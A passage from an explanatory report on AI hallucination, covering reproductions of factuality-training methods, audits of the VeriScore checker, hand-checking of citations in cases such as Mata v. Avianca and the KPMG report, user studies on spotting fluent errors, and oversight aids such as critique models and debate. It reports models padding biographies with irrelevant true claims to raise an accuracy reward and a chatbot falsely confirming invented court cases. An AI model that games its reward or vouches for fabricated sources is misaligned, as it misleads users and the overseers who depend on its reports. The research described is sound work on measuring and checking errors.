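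They also tested the models after initial fine-tuning, before any preference tuning or reinforcement learning. That later stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 percentage points and long-answer scores by less than three points. Most of the large changes in the table, including FactGRPO's errors on SimpleQA, were already present after fine-tuning. Whether a method used DPO-style training or reinforcement learning made little difference.

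Amatya and colleagues found clear examples of padding. When they asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model wrote that it had no information about him, explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This response scored 0.93 out of 1 on the accuracy term. The model had been trained without the relevance term, but adding it in a second run made no measurable difference.

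However, the comparison doesn't show that FactGRPO's training made padding more common. About 36% of its biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, and the share ranged from 36% to 46% across the models with long answers. FactGRPO averaged 1.1 such claims per biography, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. The reward failed to discourage padding, but the training run may have been too short for the model to exploit this. Chen and colleagues' comparison of reward versions is better evidence that a model can learn to pad.

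### An audit of the scores

Amatya and colleagues also tested VeriScore, because it had supplied the long-answer scores. Two of them independently labelled the same 300 claims without seeing the program's verdicts. They used the search results VeriScore retrieved, and counted a claim as unsupported if those results didn't settle it. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims that both could label.

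On the 203 claims where the two people agreed, VeriScore's verdict matched theirs 84% of the time. The search results supported 97% of the claims that VeriScore marked as supported, but also about 35% of those it marked as unsupported.

This could greatly distort a model's measured precision. VeriScore accepted about 35% of the untrained model's biography claims. If the audit's rates held for all of those claims, then out of every 100, about 34 of the 35 accepted and 23 of the 65 rejected would be supported, so the true precision would be about 57%. This estimate is rough, because the audit deliberately included equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and left out those on which the two people disagreed, which are probably the hardest.

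The same bias would affect training. If the checker often rejects true claims that need careful reading of the evidence, a model can get a higher reward by including only facts that are easy to confirm. In Kvarnholt's case, the model might leave out her research on algae pigments and keep the fact that she was a chemist.

The program that identified irrelevant claims had a similar weakness. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so padding may be less common than the scores suggest. The choice of evidence affected the results even more. When the researchers checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that gave long answers, and FactGRPO became significantly better than the untrained model.

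### Explaining the different results

The largest gap is in biography precision, where Chen and colleagues reported a 21-point gain and Amatya and colleagues' rebuilt version gained one point. Both teams used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so model size can't explain the gap, but the amount of training could. Chen and colleagues adjusted all of the model's parameters over roughly 3,700 steps, while Amatya and colleagues trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, for 400 steps. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that this tests a tenth of the original training and doesn't settle whether the method works.

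The common comparison has the same limits. It tested one small model on four sets of English questions, with a single training run per method, and used adapters and reduced training throughout. It also put FLAME at a disadvantage, because FLAME depends on training a model on its own answers, but here the fine-tuning examples for factual requests came from Llama 2. KnowRL's reward relies on a question with a known answer and a special format for the reasoning, and the biographies had neither.

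The original gains have weaknesses too. KnowRL's gain came from declining to answer more often. FLAME's gain was relative to a tuned model that was less accurate than the pretrained one, and both FLAME and FactGRPO relied on automatic checkers. A full-length rerun of FactGRPO would show whether the extra training accounts for the difference. People who don't know which model wrote which answer would have to check a sample, including the claims VeriScore rejected, to rule out a gain that exists only in VeriScore's ratings.

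Developers report larger gains. As the previous section described, both OpenAI and Artificial Analysis found fewer errors in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor. Such gains can be real even if the five rebuilt methods do little. A new model may also differ from its predecessor in size, training text, reasoning and use of search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a reward for accuracy.

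To measure the reward's effect, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model for the same amount of time, one with the reward and one without. The developer would need to count the questions each copy got right, got wrong and declined, because a change in any one of these can look like better accuracy. For long answers, the developer would need to count the relevant supported claims as well as measure precision, so that a three-word biography or a page of accurate but irrelevant claims doesn't count as progress.

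## Checking citations and sources by hand

Training for accuracy still leaves false claims in a model's answers, and whoever signs off a text that uses them is responsible for them. That person might be a lawyer filing a brief, a consultant delivering a report or a council officer approving the words on Edda Kvarnholt's memorial plaque. A program can check claims quickly, but it often relies on short search extracts. A person can open the sources and read them, in six steps:

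1. List the claims that matter.
2. Find out whether each cited work exists.
3. Read the relevant passage to see whether it supports the claim.
4. Consider whether the source is reliable and up to date.
5. Look for independent sources that agree or disagree.
6. Record the result for each claim, including the claims that nobody checked.

Checking citations by hand is slow. For *HALLUHARD* (2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims from ten chatbot answers to research questions. It took them around ten hours because they first had to understand the academic papers that the answers cited.

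### Choosing the claims

With so little time per claim, it makes sense to start with the claims that would do harm if false and those the conclusion depends on. For the plaque, these are the claims about the medal and the date of the doctorate. The lighthouse matters less, and the officer could leave it out.

Claims about little-known subjects also deserve attention, since models get these wrong most often. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists recent publications and material with restricted access as further risks. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about obscure artworks and research papers, some real and some invented for the study. The models were more likely to decline to answer about the invented items and more likely to give false answers about the real ones. The researchers suggest that a few traces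 of a subject in the training text make a model more likely to guess. A chatbot that says it has no information about a made-up chemist may therefore still invent details about a real but obscure subject such as Kvarnholt.

### Whether the cited work exists

A reader can check a reference by searching for its exact title in a library catalogue or scholarly index, then comparing the authors, year and journal. Matching only one of these isn't enough, because an invented reference often contains real parts. Fortune (2025) describes a report on health care staffing that Deloitte wrote for a Canadian province. The report credited real researchers with papers they hadn't worked on, and some of the supposed co-authors said they had never worked together. A search for the names alone would have found real people, but checking their publication lists would have exposed the error.

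Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and said the corrections didn't affect the findings. That is possible, since a claim can be true even if its citation is invented. But the report's conclusions about cost-effectiveness relied on made-up papers, so they needed other evidence.

The best-known failure to check whether a source exists occurred in Mata v. Avianca, a New York case in which a passenger sued an airline. In a March 2023 filing, his lawyers cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had asked the chatbot whether one of the cases was real, and the chatbot had said yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them, and when the judge asked for copies, the two men submitted text that ChatGPT had generated.

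Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 that June. He accepted that lawyers may use AI tools, but ruled that they remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual basis. Looking up the decisions in a legal database would have revealed the problem.

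Asking the chatbot to confirm its own reference is a poor substitute for checking it by hand. The earlier conversation is part of the model's input, so a mistake can carry over into later answers. In Fan and colleagues' tests, 3–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation.

### Whether the source supports the claim

HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, measures this problem separately from invented references. It has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers, and the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. Programming answers are scored differently. In the other three areas, a judging program takes up to five claims from each answer, searches for the cited sources and reads the full text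 where it can. It then checks whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim.

Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate across the four subjects, from 60.0% to 30.2%. The researchers give separate figures for the two kinds of failure only for the research questions:

| Model | Reference wrong | Content unsupported | Either problem |
|---|---|---|---|
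| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

Subtracting the first column from the last gives the share of claims with a correct reference that doesn't support them. Search reduced this share from about 45% to 23% for Claude, but only from 47% to 46% for GPT-5.2. Search mostly removed the errors that are easiest for a person to catch. Someone who checked only whether the references were correct would have caught 46% of Claude's faulty claims without search but only 24% with search. For GPT-5.2, the figures are 37% and 12%.

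One reason may be that a paper's title appears in many places online, while its details are usually only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. Fan and colleagues think the two models probably differed because Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers.

These rates are higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers chose difficult questions, half of them based on papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The judging program also makes mistakes. It agreed with the two students on 97% of references but on 88% of content decisions. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Search doesn't help with every subject. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it.

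A real link can mislead a checker more than an invented one. Suppose the Kvarnholt biography cites a made-up article as evidence for the Sundmark Medal. The checker can't find the article, so they have a reason to doubt the claim. Now suppose the biography links instead to the medal's official website, which works and is the best authority on who won. A checker who stops there may trust the claim more than if it had no citation, even though Kvarnholt isn't on the list of recipients.

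In a real example from Fan and colleagues, a model wrote that SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The model cited the correct paper, but according to that paper, the answers shouldn't change over time.

The checker can copy the supporting sentence from the source and put it next to the claim. If the checker can't find such a sentence, the claim is unsupported for now. If there is one, the claim should match its dates, numbers and degree of certainty. For a quotation, the checker should search the original for the exact words. According to Fortune (2025), a $290,000 report by Deloitte's Australian firm for the government contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment and references to papers that didn't exist. Chris Rudge, an academic who researches health and welfare law, noticed the fabricated references after publication. The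 firm had to give the government a partial refund.

### The KPMG report

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on customer service and AI agents. KPMG withdrew it after other organisations disputed its claims about them. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines all 45 of the report's citations. GPTZero sells a tool for finding invented citations, so it benefits from publicising such errors, but it gives its verdict on each citation and, in most cases, its reasons.

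Five citations pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 resembled a real source but had a paraphrased title or other wrong details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace. GPTZero also judged whether the sources it could match supported KPMG's claims. Combining its two lists gives these counts:

| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
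| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 that had wrong details. These are one company's judgments, and KPMG may have meant some of its footnotes to support only part of a passage. Even so, checking the references alone would have missed many of the problems.

Some of the mismatches are obvious to anyone who reads the source. KPMG wrote that the Japanese railway company JR East was using AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruption. The citation led to a 2019 press release about JR East joining an industry alliance, which didn't mention AI. In the source for a claim about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" were human employees. KPMG also described Emirates' Sara as a mobile chatbot that could change passengers' flights. Sara is a robot that can't do this,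 and the claim had no footnote, so a check limited to the citations would have missed it.

UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the Financial Times that KPMG's claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. Their statements are stronger evidence than GPTZero's reading of press releases, because these organisations know which systems they use. KPMG could have asked them before publishing. A KPMG spokesperson said the firm expects staff to follow guidelines that include "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". GPTZero suspects nobody at KPMG did this, though it has no direct evidence of how the firm reviewed the report.

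### Reliability, date and independence

A source can support a claim and still be wrong, so it helps to ask how its writer could know the fact and whether anyone has since corrected or retracted the work. If the source is a court decision, a later court may have overturned it. A source's date matters most for facts that change. For example, GPTZero found that KPMG's report on AI use in 2025 gave figures for the medical booking service Doctolib that seemed to come from 2022.

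The International Fact-Checking Network asks the many fact-checking organisations that have signed its code of principles to use primary sources where suitable ones exist. They should also check the key parts of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one is relevant. For Kvarnholt's doctorate, the university's record is a primary source, while an obituary may repeat what a relative remembered.

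Pages that copy from each other, like those that repeated the mistaken obituary described earlier, count as a single source. KPMG wrote that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, citing its own research, but the figure was 71% in its survey of chief executives from the same month. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a different question, but news articles had already repeated the 55% figure.

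Chatbots cite the KPMG report too. GPTZero's chief executive calls errors that spread this way "secondary hallucinations", according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. The checker therefore has to trace the information on each page back to where its author got it.

### What spot checks miss

People who are short of time often check a random sample of references. Suppose a research paper has 40 references, two of them invented, and the checker picks ten. The chance that one of the invented references is outside the sample is 30/40. If it is, the chance that the other is outside too is 29/39. So

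chance of missing both = 30/40 × 29/39 = 56%

| References checked | Finds neither | Finds one | Finds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 22% | 1% |
| 10 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 20 | 24% | 51% | 24% |
| 30 | 6% | 38% | 56% |

If two of 40 references are invented, a checker would have to look at 31 to bring the chance of missing both below 5%. A check of ten that finds an invented reference usually finds only one of the two, so finding one is a reason to check all the others. These figures assume that the checker recognises every invented reference in the sample.

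GPTZero says it has found hallucinated citations in papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. South Africa withdrew its national AI policy because at least six of its 67 academic citations were faulty, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*. If exactly six were faulty, a random check of ten citations would have missed all six 36% of the time.

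Spot checks are much better at revealing widespread problems. Only five of KPMG's 45 citations were accurate, so checking two at random would have turned up at least one bad citation 99% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to checking whether sources support the claims. If 40 claims had the failure rate that HalluHard measured for Claude with search, about nine would have a correct reference that didn't support them. A random check of ten claims would find at least one of these about 95% of the time, but on average it would find only two and leave seven in the text. Correcting the text would require reading the sources for the other 30 claims.

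Confirming that a work exists is usually quicker than reading it, so a reasonable compromise is to look up all 40 references, read the sources for every claim that matters, and read a random sample of the rest. If the sample contains errors, the checker should read more of the remaining sources or remove the claims that depend on them.

### Recording what nobody checked

A tick next to a paragraph doesn't show whether someone read its sources or only tried the links. It is more useful to keep a record for each claim. For the plaque, it might look like this:

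| Claim | Evidence | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in 1949 | University record | Contradicted: the year is 1953 | Correct the date |
| Received the Sundmark Medal | Full list of recipients | Contradicted: she isn't on it | Delete |
| Directed a marine laboratory | The laboratory's annual report | Supported, by one source | Keep |
| Father kept a lighthouse | None | Not checked | Leave off the plaque |

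The record should show where the evidence is in each source, so that someone else can repeat the check. It should also distinguish "searched and found nothing" from "not checked". If the officer later wants to add the lighthouse, a colleague can then see that nobody has looked for evidence yet. For a fact that may change, such as the name of a laboratory's current director, the record should also include the date of the check.

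## How well people notice fluent errors

People check an answer by hand only if something prompts them to, and a fluent error may give them no reason to. Researchers have run experiments on how often readers become suspicious, whether they then look anything up, and how often they use a false answer.

### Doubting, checking and relying

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, review research on people who use chatbots for tasks such as getting health advice or choosing a product. They separate three things that studies often merge: skepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (using at least one source to check it) and reliance (using the answer in a decision).

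Any of these can happen without the others. The officer approving Edda Kvarnholt's plaque might doubt the claim about the medal but approve it anyway because there is no time to look it up. A colleague who looks up every claim out of habit might find an obituary that repeats the mistake and become more confident in it. Someone who only wants to know Kvarnholt's field might believe the claim about the medal but never use it. So a survey of how much people trust a chatbot can't measure how many of its errors they would pass on.

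### Subtle errors, obvious errors and a warning

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) measured how much people doubted AI-generated answers. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: a true one, one with a subtle fabrication and one with an obvious fabrication. For a question about the sun's colour when viewed from space, the true answer was white, the subtly false one was pale violet, and the obviously false one was neon green, with the added claim that space agencies had been guarding the secret.

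The 419 participants were adults in the US, recruited through Prolific. Each rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 to 5. For about half of them, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Errors detected, no warning | Errors detected, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
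| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

Without a warning, participants detected a quarter of the subtle errors and about half of the obvious ones. A rating of 3, the middle of the scale, probably counted as a miss, so some misses may come from people who were unsure. But subtly false answers were rated above 3 on average.

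Participants also said they recognised false answers by their unverifiable claims (71%), errors of logic (58%) and lack of common sense (58%). These signs can help people spot an answer that describes a neon-green sun, but not one that gives the wrong date for Kvarnholt's doctorate, because 1949 is as logical and sensible as 1953.

The warning helped a little. Out of 100 subtle errors, participants who saw it caught about six more than those who didn't, but still missed 68. Once other factors were taken into account, the warning explained only 1–2% of the variation in ratings of false answers. It didn't lower ratings of true answers, so it didn't simply make people doubt everything equally.

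The warning also had no significant effect on how often people clicked "like" or "share", although it did increase how often they clicked "dislike" on false answers. Across both groups, participants liked 52% of the subtly false answers and disliked 28%, compared with 71% and 10% for true answers. If a developer trained a model on such clicks, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, the feedback would favor true answers but would still be more positive than negative for subtly false ones.

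Participants were probably more alert than ordinary users, because two-thirds of the answers were false and every answer came with a question about its accuracy. They also saw the warning in a new setting, whereas regular chatbot users see the same line every day and may stop reading it. But participants had nothing to lose by accepting a false answer. An old model wrote the false answers on request, so they may differ from the errors a current model makes by accident.

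### Whether people check

Noticing errors from the text alone may matter less when users can easily search the web. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested this with 199 people on Prolific. Each person answered six difficult multiple-choice questions. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 supplied an answer to each question, and three of its answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

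Checking was mostly a matter of habit. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites on all six questions, while 63 never did. Only 13% used no help at all, if further messages to the chatbot count as help. Participants were no more likely to visit another website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult other sources and more likely to accept wrong answers. Trust may discourage checking, but the researchers asked about trust after the task. Catching the chatbot in a mistake probably lowers the trust people report, which may explain part of the relationship.

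Visiting more websites made no detectable difference to participants' accuracy. The chatbot's accuracy mattered most, and participants' odds of answering correctly were nearly eight times higher when the chatbot had been right. Yazan and colleagues think many participants treated the chatbot's answer as a starting point and stopped once they found a single source that agreed with it.

Another possible explanation is that the researchers deliberately picked questions on which online sources conflict. One asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, which a Wikipedia article ranks ahead of Colombia. Web search would probably help more with a question such as when Kvarnholt completed her doctorate, if the university's record is online.

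The answer key is also open to dispute. For the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, the correct answer was 2009 (France) and the chatbot's wrong answer was 2000 (Estonia). The researchers say 2000 would be right under a slightly different wording, so a participant who accepted it after some research wasn't especially gullible.

Participants who visited other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting a second AI to check the first. But their analysis also found that participants did no better on the questions for which they used other AI tools more than usual, so the difference in accuracy may come from the people rather than the tools.

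The browser extension also limits who the results apply to. Most people who opened the study left when they learned that they had to install it. Those who stayed knew that the researchers could see which pages they opened, which might have led them to check more than they otherwise would.

### Warm and polite wording

Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a warm chatbot and the rest a neutral one. Both gave the same information, but the warm one opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and offered to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer. For a typical participant, the probability rose from about 35% to about 53%.

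The estimate is very uncertain. Its margin of error runs from almost no effect to nearly a fourfold increase in the odds (p = .030), and the researchers tested many relationships, which makes a chance finding more likely. Warmth had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the chatbot across right and wrong answers combined, how often they checked, or how many questions they got right. Accuracy could stay much the same because people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer often chose one of the other two wrong options.

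In a Penn State study, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). They also found that verification tools could make users more sceptical, but Yazan and colleagues' results show that people who have tools available don't always use them or find the right answer.

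Polite wording seems to have made people less susceptible to a chatbot's errors in an experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. They gave 196 students at Clemson University and the US military academy at West Point a quiz of 30 hard multiple-choice questions. Some students worked alone, some had a simulated chatbot with neutral wording, and some had one that added phrases such as "with respect". The chatbot was wrong on nine questions. In one wrong answer, it said Hearst Castle in California was designed by an Italian immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni, rather than by Julia Morgan.

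| Result | No chatbot (76 students) | Neutral chatbot (68) | Polite chatbot (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz score | 39% | 68% | 69% |
| Chose the chatbot's answer when it was right, as published | – | 64% | 62% |
| Chose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong, as published | – | 25% | 20% |

The last row can't be taken at face value. It implies that students accepted only a quarter or a fifth of the wrong answers, which is inconsistent with the quiz scores. If the polite group had accepted 62% of the 21 right answers, they would have got 13 of those questions right. They could have got at most about seven of the other nine right, because they accepted the chatbot's wrong answer on the rest. Their total would then be at most about 20 out of 30, or 67%, but they scored 69%.

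The numbers do fit if the percentages are shares of all 30 questions. In that case, students with the neutral chatbot accepted about 7.5 of its nine wrong answers, or 83%, and students with the polite one accepted six, or 67%. Both groups would then have accepted a larger share of wrong answers than the published figures suggest, and politeness would have helped more. The paper's measures of how well students told right answers from wrong ones seem to use the same percentages, so they are probably unreliable too.

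Following the chatbot was a sensible strategy for these students. They got only 39% right on their own, and copying the chatbot every time would have given them 70%, slightly more than either group achieved. People who accept so many wrong answers aren't necessarily careless. When a reader knows much less than the chatbot and the task provides no other source, accepting nearly everything gives the best score, even though it means accepting errors too.

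Politeness itself may not have made the difference. Students with the polite chatbot found the quiz more mentally demanding, which suggests that they read the answers more attentively. Pak and colleagues point out that the unfamiliar wording could have caused this. Some of the polite versions also contained hints. The one about Fabbroni ended with the remark that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which sounds like advice to check. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the chatbot, so a survey of trust wouldn't have shown the effect.

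The results on warmth and politeness don't necessarily conflict. An enthusiastic "Amazing question!" and a stiff "with respect" are different ways of being friendly, and only Yazan and colleagues' participants had a search engine. Neither effect is well enough established for a developer to choose a style based on it.

### Knowledge, uncertainty, time and money

In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who said they were familiar with a topic were more likely than others to accept the chatbot's wrong answer and less likely to find the right one. They did better than others when the chatbot was right, so familiarity seems to have made them readier to agree with it in both cases. Actual knowledge of a subject ought to help, because a specialist can recognise an error without looking it up.

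Using a chatbot may also make people feel more knowledgeable. Pak and colleagues randomly assigned students to work with or without a chatbot, and had them rate their knowledge of each topic before any chatbot answer appeared. Students with a chatbot rated themselves about 2.7 on average, and those without rated themselves 1.9. The students learned after each question whether they had got it right, so better scores may have encouraged those with a chatbot. Neither study tested what participants actually knew about the subjects.

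Knowledge of chatbots looks more useful. In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who were more familiar with AI and chatbot terms did better when the chatbot was wrong, even though they didn't check more often. They may have been better at judging what they found. This is also a correlation that might reflect education or general ability.

A chatbot could help people notice its errors by saying how sure it is. Yazan and colleagues discuss a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues that tested how expressed uncertainty affected people answering medical questions. According to Yazan and colleagues, the uncertainty didn't prompt participants to look for more information. Participants who searched the web were less likely to agree blindly and got more answers right, but people with AI help were still less accurate overall than people without it.

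Expressions of uncertainty can help a reader decide what to check only if they appear more often on wrong claims than on right ones. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, five of them wrong, and hedges on four of the wrong ones and ten of the right ones. A reader who checks the 14 hedged claims will find four of the five errors. If the chatbot hedges on everything, or a general warning appears under every answer, the reader has to check all 100 claims or guess which ones to check.

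None of these experiments varied how much time people had or how much they earned for being right, so they can't show whether more time or money would help. Yazan and colleagues offered a bonus of £0.10 a question, or £0.60 in all, which is too little to justify spending ten more minutes on a search. Wen and colleagues also paid evaluators more for correct verdicts, but the evaluators still accepted most of the tuned model's wrong answers on the reading test.

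### Fewer errors, less attention

People who work with automated systems tend to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers call this automation bias. A related problem is complacency, where people check less because the system is usually right. If people become complacent with chatbots, they will lose some of the benefit of a more accurate model.

The number of errors that get past a reader depends on how many there are and how many the reader catches:

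errors remaining = error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose 5% of a model's claims are wrong and readers catch 60% of the errors. A better model gets 2% of its claims wrong, but readers read less carefully and catch 20% of the errors.

| Per 1,000 claims | Earlier model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Caught by readers | 30 | 4 |
| Remaining | 20 | 16 |

The new model makes 60% fewer errors, but the share of claims with errors that readers miss falls by only 20%, from 2% to 1.6%. A smaller improvement in the model could leave readers worse off. If the new model got 3% of its claims wrong and readers still caught only 20% of the errors, they would miss errors in 2.4% of claims. They would have to catch more than a third of the errors to miss fewer than before.

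The share of errors that readers catch can also fall even when they stay just as attentive, because a better model may stop making its most obvious errors first. Without a warning, participants in Nahar and colleagues' study caught 25% of subtle errors and 48% of obvious ones. If 20 of the earlier model's 50 errors were subtle and 30 were obvious, readers like these would catch about 39% of them. If 18 of the better model's 20 errors were subtle and two were obvious, the same readers would catch about 28%.

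The evidence that vigilance falls comes mainly from other kinds of automation. Pak and colleagues describe the "lumberjack effect", which Onnasch and colleagues called by that name in 2014 because taller trees fall harder. As a system becomes more advanced and reliable, people perform better and have less work to do, but they also depend on it more, so its failures do more damage. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trust chatbots more check less, which is consistent with this effect, though the reservation about when they asked about trust still applies.

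Neither of these shows whether readers of chatbot answers become less careful as a model improves, or by how much. Testing that would require giving similar groups of people chatbots with different error rates and comparing the share of errors each group caught. Each of the three experiments fixed the share of wrong answers, at 67% (Nahar and colleagues), 50% (Yazan and colleagues) and 30% (Pak and colleagues). Comparing detection rates across the experiments wouldn't isolate the effect of the error rate, because the questions, participants and ways of checking also differed.

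All three shares are also far higher than the error rates OpenAI has reported for typical ChatGPT conversations, where around 1% of claims were incorrect. An experiment with realistic error rates would be expensive. Yazan and colleagues collected 1,194 answers from participants, and the chatbot had been wrong in 597 of those cases. At an error rate of 2%, they would have needed almost 30,000 answers to include as many chatbot errors. Each participant would also have to read enough correct answers to get used to the chatbot being right, which might take days or weeks of ordinary use.

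## Using AI models to help people check

People often have too little time or knowledge to check a chatbot's answer well. The two students in Fan and colleagues' study needed about ten hours to check 120 claims, and a chatbot can write that many in minutes. As models take on harder work, people may be unable to judge the answers even with plenty of time. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, and many of their proposals use AI models to help people check.

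The proposals assume that finding a flaw is easier than avoiding one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with simple tasks such as alphabetizing words. A model has to place every word correctly to get a list right, but it only has to point out two neighbouring words in the wrong order to show that a list is wrong. Similarly, whoever writes Edda Kvarnholt's biography has to get ten claims right, while a critic only needs one document that gives 1953 as the year of her doctorate. The critic loses this advantage if it has to rely on memory and has no better information than the writer.

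### Models that write critiques

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise passages and to criticise summaries. They then asked people to find flaws in summaries, either unaided or with eight model-written critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. People found these flaws 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

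The critiques could also have led people to report flaws that weren't there. To test this, the researchers asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to judge the reported flaws. They accepted 71% of the flaws found with help and 73% of those found without it, so the extra flaws were about as likely to be real. Most of them were minor, though, and even with help people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

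Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise improved faster than the difficulty increased. The models were better at telling good summaries from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong with the bad ones, and this gap didn't clearly shrink as the models grew. A person who sees only the written critiques may therefore miss flaws that the model can detect but doesn't describe.

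Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried the method on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

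CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who worked from its critiques often deleted comments but less often added any. Together, the contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and some contractors may have believed critiques that described problems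 that didn't exist. But the figures suggest that training data still contains errors after raters approve it. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the improved judgments, so we don't know how much better its answers would have been.

### Debates between models

A critique is of little use to someone who can't tell whether it is right. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, lets another model respond to the critique. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge, who may know much less than they do, picks one of the answers. Irving and colleagues hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

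Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single model, which argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest.

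| Help given to the judge | Human judges | Model judge (GPT-4-Turbo) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% correct | 48% correct |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. When only one model argued, the added persuasiveness made the model judge less accurate, which resembles what can happen when developers train a chatbot on approval. In debates, it made the judge more accurate, because the models improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones.

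Much of this success may depend on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. If two models debated whether Kvarnholt had won the Sundmark Medal, a list of recipients would settle the question, but only if one of the models could find and quote it. The judge also needs a right answer to choose from, and would have none if the models argued about whether she finished her doctorate in 1949 or 1951.

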